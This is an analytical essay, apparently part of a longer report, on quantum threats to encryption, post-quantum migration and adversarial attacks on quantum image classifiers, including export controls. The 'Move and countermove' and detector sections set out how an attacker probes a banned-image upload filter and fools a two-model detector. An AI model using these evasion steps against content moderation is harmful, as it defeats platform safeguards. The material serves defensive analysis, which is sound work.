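For a real RSA number, which has 617 digits, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer calculates the remainders for a vast number of powers in superposition, then uses interference to cancel most of the outcomes that don't fit the period. As of October 2025, 15 was still the largest number a quantum computer had factored without cheating, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025).

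Shor's algorithm also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, in which the owner makes her public key by adding a known point on a curve to itself a secret number of times. That number is her private key. Shor's algorithm doesn't break symmetric ciphers such as AES, where both sides already share a key. The best general quantum attack on these ciphers is Grover's search, which cuts the work of finding a 256-bit key from 2²⁵⁶ trials to about 2¹²⁸, still far more than is feasible.

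### Reading stolen messages later

An attacker can copy encrypted messages now and decrypt them once she has a quantum computer. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose, as CBS News reports in *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

Lindsay describes the danger with three quantities. Let Q be the date when an attacker gets a suitable quantum computer, S the date when the defender finishes switching to safe encryption, and L the length of time a secret has to last. A message sent just before the switch stays sensitive until S + L, so every secret is safe only if

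Q > S + L

If Q falls between S and S + L, new messages are safe but the attacker can read old ones that still matter. If Q comes before S, she can read current messages too.

Digital signatures prove who sent a message or a software update. An attacker can't forge one until she has a quantum computer, and a forgery made in 2035 doesn't affect an update that a computer checked and installed in 2026. Companies therefore upgraded encryption first. Signatures have since become the main concern, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* (2026), because a forged login or software update could let an attacker take over a system. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, aims to finish upgrading both encryption and signatures by 2029.

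### A defence that runs on ordinary computers

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers and uses mathematical problems that neither ordinary nor quantum computers are known to solve efficiently. The main standards use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The underlying problem amounts to solving equations that contain small errors.

Suppose the owner of a key has two secret numbers, 3 and 5, and does all arithmetic on remainders after division by 17. Then 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 leaves 7, and 11 × 3 + 4 × 5 leaves 2. The owner publishes the multipliers with slightly wrong answers, 8 and 1. An attacker who solves these equations exactly gets 9 and 1 instead of 3 and 5. With two unknowns she could try every pair, but the smallest version of ML-KEM, the main standard for agreeing on keys, has 512 unknowns.

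Switching to post-quantum encryption adds a modest amount of data to each connection. One key exchange takes 2,272 bytes with a medium-sized version of ML-KEM, compared with 64 bytes for a modern elliptic-curve exchange (Patton and Schwabe, 2025, *Prepping for post-quantum*). By October 2025, most human-generated web traffic through Cloudflare already used post-quantum encryption.

Defenders could also use quantum key distribution, which sends keys as quantum signals so that eavesdropping causes detectable errors. But it needs new networks, and Lindsay expected the classical defence to provide most of the protection. Defenders can therefore protect email against an attacker with a quantum computer without owning one themselves, whereas the proposed advantage for quantum classifiers requires the defender to have one first.

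### Lindsay's argument

Lindsay, a political scientist, argues that the quantum threat to encryption is self-denying, because the more credible it becomes, the harder people work to prevent it. He compares it to British fears of bombing. In 1932 the politician Stanley Baldwin warned that the bomber would always get through, but such fears encouraged Britain to build the air defences that defeated many German bombers in 1940.

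Lindsay thought defenders would most likely switch to safe encryption long before a suitable quantum computer existed, leaving nothing valuable to decrypt. He thought the least likely outcome was a breakthrough before safe encryption was ready. Between these, he took seriously the possibility that an attacker could read some old data, partly because organisations would switch at different speeds.

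He also doubted that anyone could keep a working machine secret the way Britain kept its codebreaking computers secret after the Second World War. In the 1940s the British government employed many of the best people in the field. Companies now lead quantum computing, and journalists follow their progress closely.

Even a successful codebreaker has to find the messages that matter, work out what they mean and get the results to someone who can act on them. Lindsay's example is Venona, a US project that decrypted Soviet intelligence messages from the 1940s. It succeeded because Soviet agents had reused keys meant to be used only once. The Americans read only a small fraction of the messages before the Soviet Union found out and changed its system.

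Venona also shows how long intercepted messages can stay useful. Analysts kept working on them after the Soviet Union had switched, and their work helped uncover the Cambridge spy ring and the spies inside the US atomic bomb project. The switch protected new messages but not those the United States already held. If attackers have been storing today's traffic, they will also keep this part of their advantage after the switch to post-quantum cryptography.

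### Did the threat provoke its own defence?

Attackers' prospects have improved faster than Lindsay expected. In 2020 he cited an estimate that breaking RSA would take 20 million qubits, and thought it too optimistic to expect such a machine within ten years. Craig Gidney of Google, who helped produce that estimate, lowered it to under a million in 2025.

Estimates of the number of qubits needed to break P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, fell further in March 2026. One was under 500,000 superconducting qubits, and another, by the company Oratomic, was only about 10,000 neutral-atom qubits. These figures are lower than Lindsay's partly because P-256 takes fewer qubits to break than RSA at the usual key sizes. Neutral-atom machines are much slower than superconducting ones, so needing fewer qubits doesn't make the attack faster.

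According to Help Net Security, Oratomic's design uses about three or four atoms per logical qubit. That is well beyond what anyone has demonstrated, since Quantinuum's best logical qubit took up 73 of its machine's 98 ions. But the gap in the number of physical qubits has narrowed sharply. The smallest estimate of the number needed is now about nine times what IBM's 1,121-qubit Condor chip has, while the 20 million that Lindsay cited in 2020 was more than 200,000 times what prototypes had then. The chief technology officer of IBM's Quantum Safe business has said the first attacks could come as early as 2029.

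Defenders have responded too. A US executive order of 22 June 2026 requires the most important federal systems to use post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track*. Other federal systems have until 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Britain aims to finish its high-priority systems by 2031 and the rest by 2035.

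Lindsay's inequality shows how much these dates leave exposed:

| How long the secret matters | Safe if no attacker has the machine before (switch at end of 2030) | Safe if no attacker has the machine before (switch at end of 2035) |
|---|---|---|
| One month | January 2031 | January 2036 |
| 10 years | End of 2040 | End of 2045 |
| 25 years | End of 2055 | End of 2060 |
| 50 years | End of 2080 | End of 2085 |

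Lindsay's optimism still looks reasonable for short-lived secrets if defenders meet the 2030 deadline and no machine that can break the encryption arrives early. For a weapon design that must stay secret for 25 years, his best outcome requires attackers to have no such machine until the middle of the century. That seems unlikely on present trends, so attackers will probably be able to read some old secrets that still matter. If the first attacks came in 2029, they would come before all the federal deadlines.

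The argument that the threat is self-denying therefore holds better for future messages than for past ones. As Lindsay himself says, it also depends on people acting in time, and many have until 2035.

### An attack on the replacement

The replacement itself came under attack on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which it said an unreleased version of its AI model Claude had produced. One described a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standard for signatures.

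The weakness comes from the way ML-KEM builds its table of multipliers. A table for 512 unknowns would normally contain 262,144 independent numbers, but ML-KEM uses blocks with a repeating structure, so 1,024 numbers determine all of it. This makes the scheme faster and its messages shorter, but it also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit. Lattices without this structure are less efficient, and Anthropic reported no improved attack on them.

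CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, gives the new algorithm's running time, leaving out some smaller factors, as

n^(p(k) · log n)

Here n is the size of each structured block, k is the number of blocks along each side of the table, and p(k) is a polynomial in k. For a fixed k, the required computation grows with n much more slowly than the exponential rate cryptographers had expected. If, for illustration, p(k) is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the required computation from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. If the growth were exponential, the same doubling would raise it from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹²⁸.

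But the stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and add more blocks, which raises p(k) and makes this attack harder. CIRG found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard. That number has 302 digits. If every atom in the observable universe had performed a trillion operations a second since the Big Bang, the total would have about 110 digits.

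Press accounts disagree about how large a machine the attack would need. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) cites three reviewers as saying it would take at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits, while Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* (2026) mentions billions of reliable qubits. CIRG gives the number of operations but not the number of qubits, and NPR may have confused the two. An algorithm can reuse the same qubits for many operations, so the qubit count could be far smaller than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Even so, the number of operations alone rules out the attack in practice.

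Outside experts mostly agreed that the attack poses little practical threat. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that it matters only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth. A cryptographer at the University of Auckland thought the result was real mathematics but over-hyped, according to News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026). CIRG and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both advised organisations to continue switching to post-quantum encryption. The older encryption is far easier for a quantum computer to break, so delay would leave defenders worse off.

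The result still matters for the longer term. Anthropic said it had lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026). CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the real standards easier to break. It recommends combining two schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, and building systems that let engineers replace a scheme quickly.

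Earlier results in 2026 also raised doubts about lattice-based cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard. Anthropic's model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice, and restoring the original security would require doubling the key size. The US standards agency, NIST, then dropped HAWK from consideration, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*.

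In August, Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services claimed to have found a fast quantum algorithm for a problem closely related to lattices. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry responded with a theorem that appears to rule out his approach, and Simon revised his paper in October. *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026) notes that neither side has described a practical attack on ML-KEM.

### A warning about ordinary computers

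On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up the switch immediately. It mentioned both quantum computers and new discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government, but didn't name the companies or the encryption at risk. The discoveries appear to be separate from the lattice papers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026).

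On the same day, the NSA and two other US government bodies said in a joint statement that recent advances in AI did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. The two documents are compatible, because a switch that takes years has to start well before an attack is widespread, and the joint statement does not rule out a threat to a few targets.

The browser makers Google and Mozilla responded within days by moving away from P-256. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning on sites whose certificates depend on authorities that use the curve. Just over half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key, according to figures in CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi said there was no sign that either company believed anyone could break P-256 in practice today.

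Mozilla said nobody had told it what the discoveries were. *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026) reports that Mozilla was assuming "a substantial advance in classical cryptanalysis", meaning a better way to break encryption on ordinary computers. Mozilla thought well-resourced states might already pose a narrow threat to valuable targets.

If Mozilla is right, some attackers could get some of the expected benefits of a quantum computer without having one. A state that had spent billions on a quantum codebreaker could then find that its rivals had a cheaper method. The owner of a quantum classifier faces a similar risk, because a better simulation method or surrogate could let an attacker catch up without quantum hardware.

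The events of 2026 also weaken Lindsay's expectation that cryptographers would have plenty of warning. The warnings they got left out important details. In March, Google withheld its improved attack on elliptic curves and published only a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the method exists without revealing how it works. The December discoveries were still secret when browser makers acted on them. Outsiders can prepare after such warnings, but they can't calculate for themselves how much time they have.

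### Why classifiers are harder to protect

Encryption can recover from a broken scheme because its designers state in advance what its security depends on. ML-KEM's designers published the exact equations an attacker would have to solve, at the sizes in use, and invited others to try. Cloudflare's *NIST's first post-quantum standards* (2024) recounts that NIST opened its competition in 2016 and that cryptographers submitted 82 algorithms to the first round. After years of public attacks on the candidates, NIST chose four in 2022 and published the first three standards in 2024.

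None of the assumptions behind these standards is certain. No one has proved that the lattice problem is hard, and the theorems that support its hardness describe how difficulty grows with size, not how hard the problem is at the sizes in use. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) criticises an argument for using ML-KEM alone that relies on such a theorem and on the lack of a known attack. But the assumption that the lattice problem is hard is precise enough for others to test, so a result like Anthropic's can change people's confidence in it by a definite amount.

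Quantum classifiers have no comparable assumption. The closest is the claim that they use features ordinary computers can't compute. Nobody has stated this as a problem with a specified circuit size, a limit on queries and a minimum effort for the attacker. Even proving the claim wouldn't show that the classifiers are hard to fool. The certificates described earlier need no such assumption, but ordinary classifiers can have them too.

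An imperfect copy is also much more useful for attacking a classifier than for attacking encryption. A private key with a third of its bits wrong decrypts nothing, but in the earlier example with weighted sums, a surrogate that was wrong about almost a third of the pixels still produced a successful attack at ε = 0.2. A defender therefore has to stop the attacker from getting even a rough copy, which is harder than keeping a key secret.

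Stealing data now to use later also works differently against classifiers than against encryption. An attacker can't change a label that a classifier gave last year, so old inputs and labels are useful mainly for training a surrogate. But if she steals the design of a quantum classifier that is too large to simulate, she can keep it until she can rent a machine that runs it. The defender can retrain the classifier before then, while the owner of a stolen message has no similar remedy. But retraining helps only if attacks on the old classifier fail on the new one, and attacks have often transferred between quantum classifiers of similar design.

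Defenders can also switch to another encryption scheme when one fails. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that cryptographers design with the expectation that their algorithms will become obsolete. According to FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*, NIST standardised a second signature scheme, SLH-DSA, because it uses different mathematics from ML-DSA, and NIST is evaluating further backups. If someone broke ML-DSA, a software company could sign the same updates with SLH-DSA, although the signatures would be larger.

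The owner of a classifier that proved easy to fool would have no such standard to switch to. She would have to train a different model, which would make different mistakes on ordinary images, and then test how well it resisted attack.

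## How would the contest between attackers and defenders unfold?

If a quantum classifier does resist classical attackers, the contest will depend mainly on how fast those attackers can catch up. They can buy or rent a quantum computer, copy the classifier on an ordinary computer, or design an attack around its defences. Either of the last two may take less time than the defender needs to put the classifier into service.

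### The four cases

Each side may or may not have quantum hardware, which gives four cases:

| Defender | Attacker | Expected result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Attacks transfer easily between undefended networks, and adversarial training stops many of them | Strong: years of experiments, including deliberate attempts to break published defences |
| Quantum | Ordinary | A classifier with amplitude encoding resists most transferred attacks, and one with angle encoding often doesn't | Limited: simulations that mostly agree, plus one five-qubit hardware test |
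| Ordinary | Quantum | Attacks may fool undefended networks, but adversarially trained ones resist | Weak: simulations that disagree, with no sign that these attacks beat ordinary ones |
| Quantum | Quantum | White-box attacks succeed, and attacks transfer between similar quantum classifiers | Good for white-box attacks (simulations and small hardware tests), limited for transfer |

West and colleagues simulated all four cases in their 2022 benchmark. Pira and Rebentrost still treat built-in quantum robustness as a hypothesis, and suggest it might help against specific classes of attack rather than all of them.

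In the results for a quantum defender and an attacker with an ordinary computer, the attacker didn't try to simulate the target, although every circuit was small enough to simulate. A good surrogate could have made her as successful as an attacker with a quantum computer.

In the invented figures used earlier, an ordinary classifier keeps 50% accuracy whether or not the attacker has a quantum computer, but a quantum classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 55% if the attacker has one. A defender who buys a quantum computer should therefore expect the attacker to buy one too.

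The defender also loses accuracy on unaltered images, where QVC500 scored between about 4 and 19 points lower than ConvNet in the benchmark. Suppose the loss is 10 points and every mistake does equal harm. A gain of 30 points under attack then outweighs this loss only if attackers have altered more than a quarter of all inputs, and a gain of 5 points only if they have altered more than two thirds. Few systems face attacks that often, so to accept the loss, the defender would need a reason to think that a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

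### Move and countermove

Suppose a website uses a quantum classifier to block banned images, and an attacker wants to upload one. The attacks she computed on ordinary networks now mostly fail, so she starts probing the classifier.

The attacker can see only whether the site accepts an upload, but that may be enough. She takes an image the site accepts and blends it with the banned one. By halving the remaining range with each upload, she needs only ten uploads to find where the site starts rejecting the blend, to within a thousandth of the distance between the two images. She then tries small random changes around that point and keeps those that bring the image closer to the banned one without being rejected. Attackers already use this method on ordinary classifiers. It can take thousands of uploads, but it doesn't require a gradient or a quantum computer.

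The randomness of quantum measurement can help the attacker. With a thousand runs per image, the site's answer may change from one upload to the next if the classifier's output is within about 0.03 of zero. If the site accepts a borderline image 30% of the time, five attempts give her an 83% chance of getting it through. The site could store and reuse its answer for each file, but she can change one pixel and try again.

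She can also use her uploads to train a surrogate. If the circuit is too large to copy, she may be able to rent a machine that runs a similar one. At the IBM price and speed used earlier, each classification costs the site just under two cents, so 10,000 uploads would cost it about $170. The site can afford that, and limiting uploads would probably do more to stop her than the cost would.

An attacker may gain little from disturbing the qubits themselves. *Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) describes experiments in which projected gradient descent on the inputs did serious damage to a quantum classifier, but changes made directly to the quantum state had almost no effect. Lu and colleagues found such changes more damaging in their simulations.

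The defender could then change the encoding, for example to the Melbourne group's approximate one. An attacker who knows the procedure can allow for it, but Nakhl and colleagues suggest that preparing the approximation at the moment of classification may still overcome the attacker's changes. They have not tested this against an attacker who expects it.

The defender could also randomise the procedure, for example by disentangling the qubits in a different order each time. Attackers have an established response to random defences, which is to average the gradient over many random settings and look for a change that works under most of them. Athalye and colleagues used this method on ordinary networks. Random encoding would therefore help only if changes that work under one setting usually fail under the others.

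### Beating the two-model detector

The defender might then add the detector that West and colleagues proposed, which raises an alarm when an ordinary network and a quantum classifier disagree. They describe no attack designed to fool both models at once. An attacker who knows about the detector can aim at both:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ[L₁(x, t) + λL₂(x, t)])

Here t is the wrong label she wants, L₁ is the ordinary network's loss and L₂ is the quantum classifier's loss. The number λ sets how much weight she gives to the quantum classifier. The minus sign is there because she wants the loss for the wrong label to be small. If she can't compute L₂, she can use her surrogate's loss instead.

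The website uses only two labels, "allowed" and "banned", so if a change makes both models wrong, they give the same label and the detector doesn't flag it. With ten labels, the attacker's task is harder because both models have to give the same wrong label.

The attacker may not need the combined formula. In the earlier example with two weighted sums, an attack on the "shape" model alone changed both labels. An attack on a quantum surrogate alone may get past the detector in the same way.

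An attacker who only wants to cause disruption has an easier job. She can set off an alarm by fooling just the ordinary network, which requires no quantum hardware. If a vehicle stops whenever its two models disagree, an altered road sign can stop it. If a person checks every alarm, she can overwhelm that reviewer with altered images, on top of the detector's usual false alarms.

### How long would a lead last?

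A simple illustrative model compares the time attackers need with the time the defender needs. Measure everything in years from the day the defender settles on a design. Let H be the time until the attacker has suitable quantum hardware and a model trained on it, C the time until she has a classical copy, and A the time until she has an adaptive attack that works without either. If the defender takes D years to deploy the classifier, then

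useful period = min(H, C, A) − D

Suppose H is 4, C is 1, A is 2 and D is 1.5. The attacker's fastest route takes one year, so the useful period is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 years. The defence is obsolete six months before the defender fields it. None of these figures is a forecast, but changing them one or two at a time shows which matter:

| Change | H | C | A | D | Useful period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
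| None | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 years |
| Hardware takes much longer to reach attackers | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 years |
| Copying becomes harder | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 years |
| Copying and adapting both become harder | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 years |
| The defender deploys faster | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 years |

The attacker's fastest route determines when the defender's useful period ends. Keeping quantum computers away from attackers for six more years gains the defender nothing here, because copying takes only one year. Making copying harder helps until the adaptive attack becomes the fastest route. Faster deployment always helps, because each month saved adds a month to the useful period.

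These times are uncertain, which makes the defender's position worse because any of the three routes might be quick. Suppose each has a constant chance of succeeding each month, independently of the others, with average times of 4, 1 and 2 years. The first success then comes after an average of 1/(1/4 + 1 + 1/2) = 0.57 years, or about seven months. The chance that none has succeeded by the time the defender deploys, at 1.5 years, is 7%. Blocking the hardware route would raise that chance to 11%, and blocking the copying route instead would raise it to 32%.

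The useful period also depends on when the attacker can start. An attacker who copies a classifier by querying it must wait until it is deployed. If copying takes one year and adapting takes two, both counted from deployment, the useful period in the original example becomes one year instead of minus six months. The defender gets this benefit only if she keeps the design secret until deployment, because a thief who takes the circuit during development can start earlier.

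H is especially short when the defender rents her hardware. If she spends six months training and testing her classifier on a public cloud machine, an attacker with an account could spend the same six months training a similar model, although the attacker would have to guess the design.

This model does not apply to a certificate of robustness, because the certificate holds for any change up to its stated size, whatever computer or copy of the classifier the attacker has. The protection lasts as long as the classifier remains in use.

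Certificates therefore guarantee a minimum accuracy. If a quantum classifier keeps 80% accuracy under today's attacks and its owner can certify the correct label for 45% of inputs, accuracy might fall to 45% but no lower when her lead over attackers ends. But an ordinary classifier with certificates for 50% of the same inputs would have a higher guaranteed minimum and wouldn't require a quantum computer.

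### What happens when both sides invest more?

In a competition between states, both sides would probably keep spending. Political scientists call the relative ease of attack and defence the offence–defence balance. In a founding 1978 article, Robert Jervis distinguished between whether striking first is an advantage and how much defensive spending it takes to offset each dollar spent on attack. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how that amount changes as both sides spend more.

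One of their models concerns flaws in software. Suppose a program has N flaws, and the attacker and the defender each search at random. If the attacker finds a of them and the defender finds and fixes d, the expected number that the attacker can use is

a · (N − d)/N

If there are ten flaws and both sides put equal effort into finding them, the attacker has an average of 1.6 usable flaws when each side has found two, 2.5 when each has found five, 0.9 when each has found nine, and none when each has found all ten. More investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, because it finds flaws the defender has missed, but eventually helps the defender as fewer flaws remain unfixed.

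Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. The attacker must be able to exploit gaps while the defence is incomplete, and breaking through at one point must be enough for the attack to succeed. Both are true of most attacks on classifiers. The defender must also be able to secure any point by giving it full attention, and eventually to cover every point.

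Classifiers fit these last two conditions badly. A software company's fix usually removes the flaw, but a classifier retrained on an altered image may get that image right and still fail on a slightly different one. There are also far too many possible changes for a defender to work through them all. Certificates come closest to full coverage, since each one covers every permitted change to an input at once, but an attacker can look for inputs without one.

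Without certificates, a detector has more in common with missile defence, which Garfinkel and Dafoe expect to favour the attacker more and more as both sides spend. If each check catches an altered image with probability P, and the defender makes k independent checks on each, the number that get through is

a · (1 − P)ᵏ

where a is now the number of altered images. With P = 0.7 and one check each, 300 out of 1,000 get through. If both sides double their effort, 600 out of 2,000 get through. Three checks per image would cut the share to 2.7%, but only if the checks were independent. Attacks often transfer from one quantum classifier to another, so a second or third quantum check would probably add much less than the formula suggests.

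Garfinkel and Dafoe also find that the defender does better when both sides tend to discover the same flaws. Attacks transfer between similar models, so a defender who thoroughly attacks her own classifier will probably find many of the weaknesses an outsider would. But she still has to fix them, and adversarial training did little for the quantum classifiers in the Melbourne benchmark.

### What each side has to do

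The defender has to run the classifier on every input, but the attacker can compute an attack once, without time pressure, and reuse it. At the rental prices given earlier, training for one pass over 1,000 images and computing 100 attacks would cost the attacker between 1% and 2% of what the defender would pay to check one camera feed for a year.

The defender could cut the bill from about $16 million a year to about half a million by checking one frame a second instead of 30. She could also use an ordinary network to pick out the inputs worth checking. The attacker would then only have to get that network to classify an adversarial image as routine, and the image would never reach the quantum classifier.

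An attacker often finds it harder to place an attack than to compute it. If she relies on patterned glasses or a painted vehicle, she has to make an object that fools the camera in changing light and from various distances and angles. She may not know which model she faces, and a failed attempt may expose her. Suppose she has a 60% chance that her surrogate model is close enough to the target, a 50% chance that the pattern works in real conditions, and a 50% chance that nobody notices it. If these chances are independent, she succeeds 15% of the time, and a better computer improves only the first of these chances.

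Digital attackers have an advantage over physical ones because they can usually try again. If each altered file has a 5% chance of getting past a malware filter, 20 independent attempts give a 64% chance that at least one gets through. A saboteur who faces the same odds at a checkpoint but can try only once has a 5% chance. A quantum classifier could therefore be useful at the checkpoint, while one with the same robustness would do little to stop malware.

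### Secrecy and long-lived systems

Both sides have reasons to hide what they can do. Lindsay notes that attackers keep their methods secret because a defender who learns of one can fix the weakness. An attacker with a working surrogate would probably save it for an important target. The defender might think she was ahead long after she had lost her lead, because she would see no successful attacks whether her opponent was unable to attack or was waiting.

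A defender's secrecy helps for a while, particularly before deployment, but it also keeps out independent researchers who might find weaknesses before an attacker does. If the classifier depends on a secret encoding, a single leak could expose every system that uses it. Lindsay describes a similar problem in cybersecurity, called a class break, in which one method defeats a whole type of technology rather than a single target. An easy way to copy amplitude-encoded classifiers could have the same effect.

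A short lead gives little protection to equipment that stays in service for decades. A one-year lead would protect a weapon with a 30-year life for about 3% of that time. The defender could extend the protection by repeatedly replacing the classifier. If, once a design exists, attackers need two years to beat it and the defender needs 1.5 years to field it, each version gives six months of protection. To avoid gaps, the defender would have to start a new version every six months and have three in development at once. If attackers needed only one year, they would beat each design before it was fielded, so no schedule would work. Each new version would also have to resist attacks made for the previous one.

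Lindsay gives an example of a defence that went out of date in this way. After the First World War, the Royal Air Force built large acoustic mirrors on the Channel coast, which could pick up the sound of an aircraft from ten miles away or more. An aircraft flying at 100 miles an hour takes six minutes to cover ten miles, but one flying at 250 takes less than two and a half. Faster aircraft therefore left too little time to send up fighters. Britain had no adequate replacement until radar arrived a few years before the Second World War, and it had to reorganise its air defences to make good use of radar.

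### The temptation to act before a lead ends

A temporary lead can encourage the side that holds it to act before it ends. Lindsay writes that political actors are "tempted to jump through" such windows. A state whose drones had a new classifier that could see through an enemy's camouflage this year, but perhaps not next year, would have a reason to use them now. Its rival would have a reason to use its existing attacks before the classifier entered service.

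In *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies*, Krelina (2025) warns that early acquisition or unexpected use of quantum technology could create new strategic asymmetries. His clearest example is quantum sensors. If they could track submarines that carry nuclear missiles, a state might fear losing its ability to retaliate, which would make a crisis more dangerous. He says discussion of even this risk is at an early stage. Applying the same reasoning to classifiers is an inference without direct evidence.

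The stakes would usually be much lower with classifiers. Krelina expects quantum technology to improve existing military systems rather than create new kinds of weapon, and a somewhat more reliable image classifier would rarely decide a war. A government also couldn't be sure that its lead was real, since it couldn't test its classifier against attacks its rival had kept secret. That uncertainty should make a cautious government reluctant to start a conflict because of its apparent lead.

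An arms race seems more likely than a first strike. A quantum computer that trains a protective classifier can also compute attacks on other people's classifiers, so a rival can't tell from the purchase alone whether the buyer plans to defend or attack. By mid-2025 China had announced $15.3 billion of public investment in quantum technology and the United States $7.7 billion, according to Krelina. These totals include communications and sensing, and both countries have many reasons for spending that are unrelated to classifiers.

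*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* uses a model of two states to argue that both are worse off when the attacker has a moderate advantage than when the attacker has a large one or the defender has a strong one. With a moderate attacker advantage, states have to spend heavily to deter attack, and any wars are large. Classifiers are too small a part of military power to determine the balance between attack and defence, but the argument is a reason not to assume that a modest quantum advantage for attackers would be harmless.

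### The best case for each side

A defender's lead would last longest where attackers have little access to the model. Suppose an intelligence agency uses its own quantum computer to check a few satellite photographs a day. It can wait several hours for each answer, and outsiders never see the answers, so they can't use them to train a surrogate. An opponent can only paint or cover objects on the ground, without knowing whether this will work.

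If a rival state needed two years to build a similar machine and the agency took six months to deploy its classifier, its hardware lead would last 18 months. Against criminals or armed groups the lead could last much longer, and Krelina considers the near-term risk from such groups low. But the agency would need a classifier that withstands both simulation and attacks from ordinary surrogates, and nobody has yet demonstrated one.

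An attacker's most promising targets are ordinary classifiers that their owners can't easily update, such as those built into thousands of vehicles or cameras. She could compute her attacks on a rented quantum computer, and her lead would last until the owners installed adversarially trained replacements. That could take weeks for software on a server and years for equipment in the field. But no experiment has shown that the quantum computer would give her any advantage over an ordinary surrogate model.

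An attacker with a secret classical surrogate could gain more if the defender trusted a quantum classifier too much. If the defender believed that only an attacker with a quantum computer could fool the classifier, and relaxed other checks as a result, the defence would be weaker than before. The attacker could wait for a valuable target, and the defender might not discover the mistake until the attack had succeeded.

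## What can governments and armed forces do?

Governments already restrict exports of advanced quantum computers, pay for much of the research and test some military AI against deliberate deception. None of the measures described here deals with quantum attacks on machine learning. The closest is the Australian Army's funding of the Melbourne group. To act, a government would have to extend rules written for other purposes or spend on defences that work whatever computer the attacker has.

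### What the export rules cover

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the US agency that licenses sensitive exports, began requiring a licence to send an advanced quantum computer to any other country. Exporters don't need one if the destination is on a US list of countries with equivalent controls. The bureau normally approves applications for close partners and refuses them for a group of countries that includes China, Russia and Iran.

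Whether a machine needs a licence depends on how many physical qubits it has and how often its C-NOT gate, a standard operation on two qubits, goes wrong. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepts higher error rates as the number of qubits rises, because a larger machine can tolerate more errors and still correct them:

| Physical qubits | Licence needed if the average gate error is at most |
|---|---|
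| 34–99 | 0.01% |
| 100–199 | 0.1% |
| 200–349 | 0.2% |
| 350–499 | 0.3% |
| 500–699 | 0.4% |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

These limits don't apply to annealers, such as the D-Wave machine that Franco and colleagues used to verify neural networks. The rule does cover many parts and materials, including powerful refrigerators, chips that work at 4.5 kelvin or below, and purified silicon and germanium.

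Other countries, including Britain, Canada, Norway and several EU members, have adopted virtually identical controls, according to Nguyen (2025). The UK Government's *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*, for example, uses the same 4.5-kelvin limit for chips. The EU added quantum technologies to its own control list on 15 November 2025, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025) says the update brought the EU closer to the American position.

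Governments coordinated these rules outside the usual international forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, because Russia had obstructed updates to it. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026) reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies considers the rules a departure from past practice, because export controls have usually started with mature products and these came before the market for quantum computers had developed. Nguyen argues that beliefs about what quantum computers might do shaped the controls more than whether anyone could build a 2,000-qubit machine.

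### Could the rules keep the machine from an attacker?

The rules cover the machines that QVC200, the Melbourne group's 200-layer classifier, would need with full error correction. They don't cover a machine just large enough to run it without:

| Machine | Physical qubits | Gate error | Limit for that size | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For QVC200, no error correction | 10 | 0.1% | Too small to count | No |
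| Quantinuum Helios | 98 | 0.08% | 0.01% | No |
| Helios with two more ions | 100 | 0.08% | 0.1% | Yes |
| For QVC200, colour-code estimate | 1,810 | 0.08% | 0.6% | Yes |
| For QVC200, 2023 surface-code estimate | 8,000 | 0.15% | Any error rate | Yes |
| For a classifier with 50 logical qubits | About 9,000 | 0.08% | Any error rate | Yes |

Helios appears to fall just outside the US export controls. Its gate error rate is eight times too high for the controls to cover a machine with fewer than 100 qubits. With two more ions, it would be covered, because the controls apply at higher error rates in the next band. Other US restrictions could still block a sale to a particular buyer.

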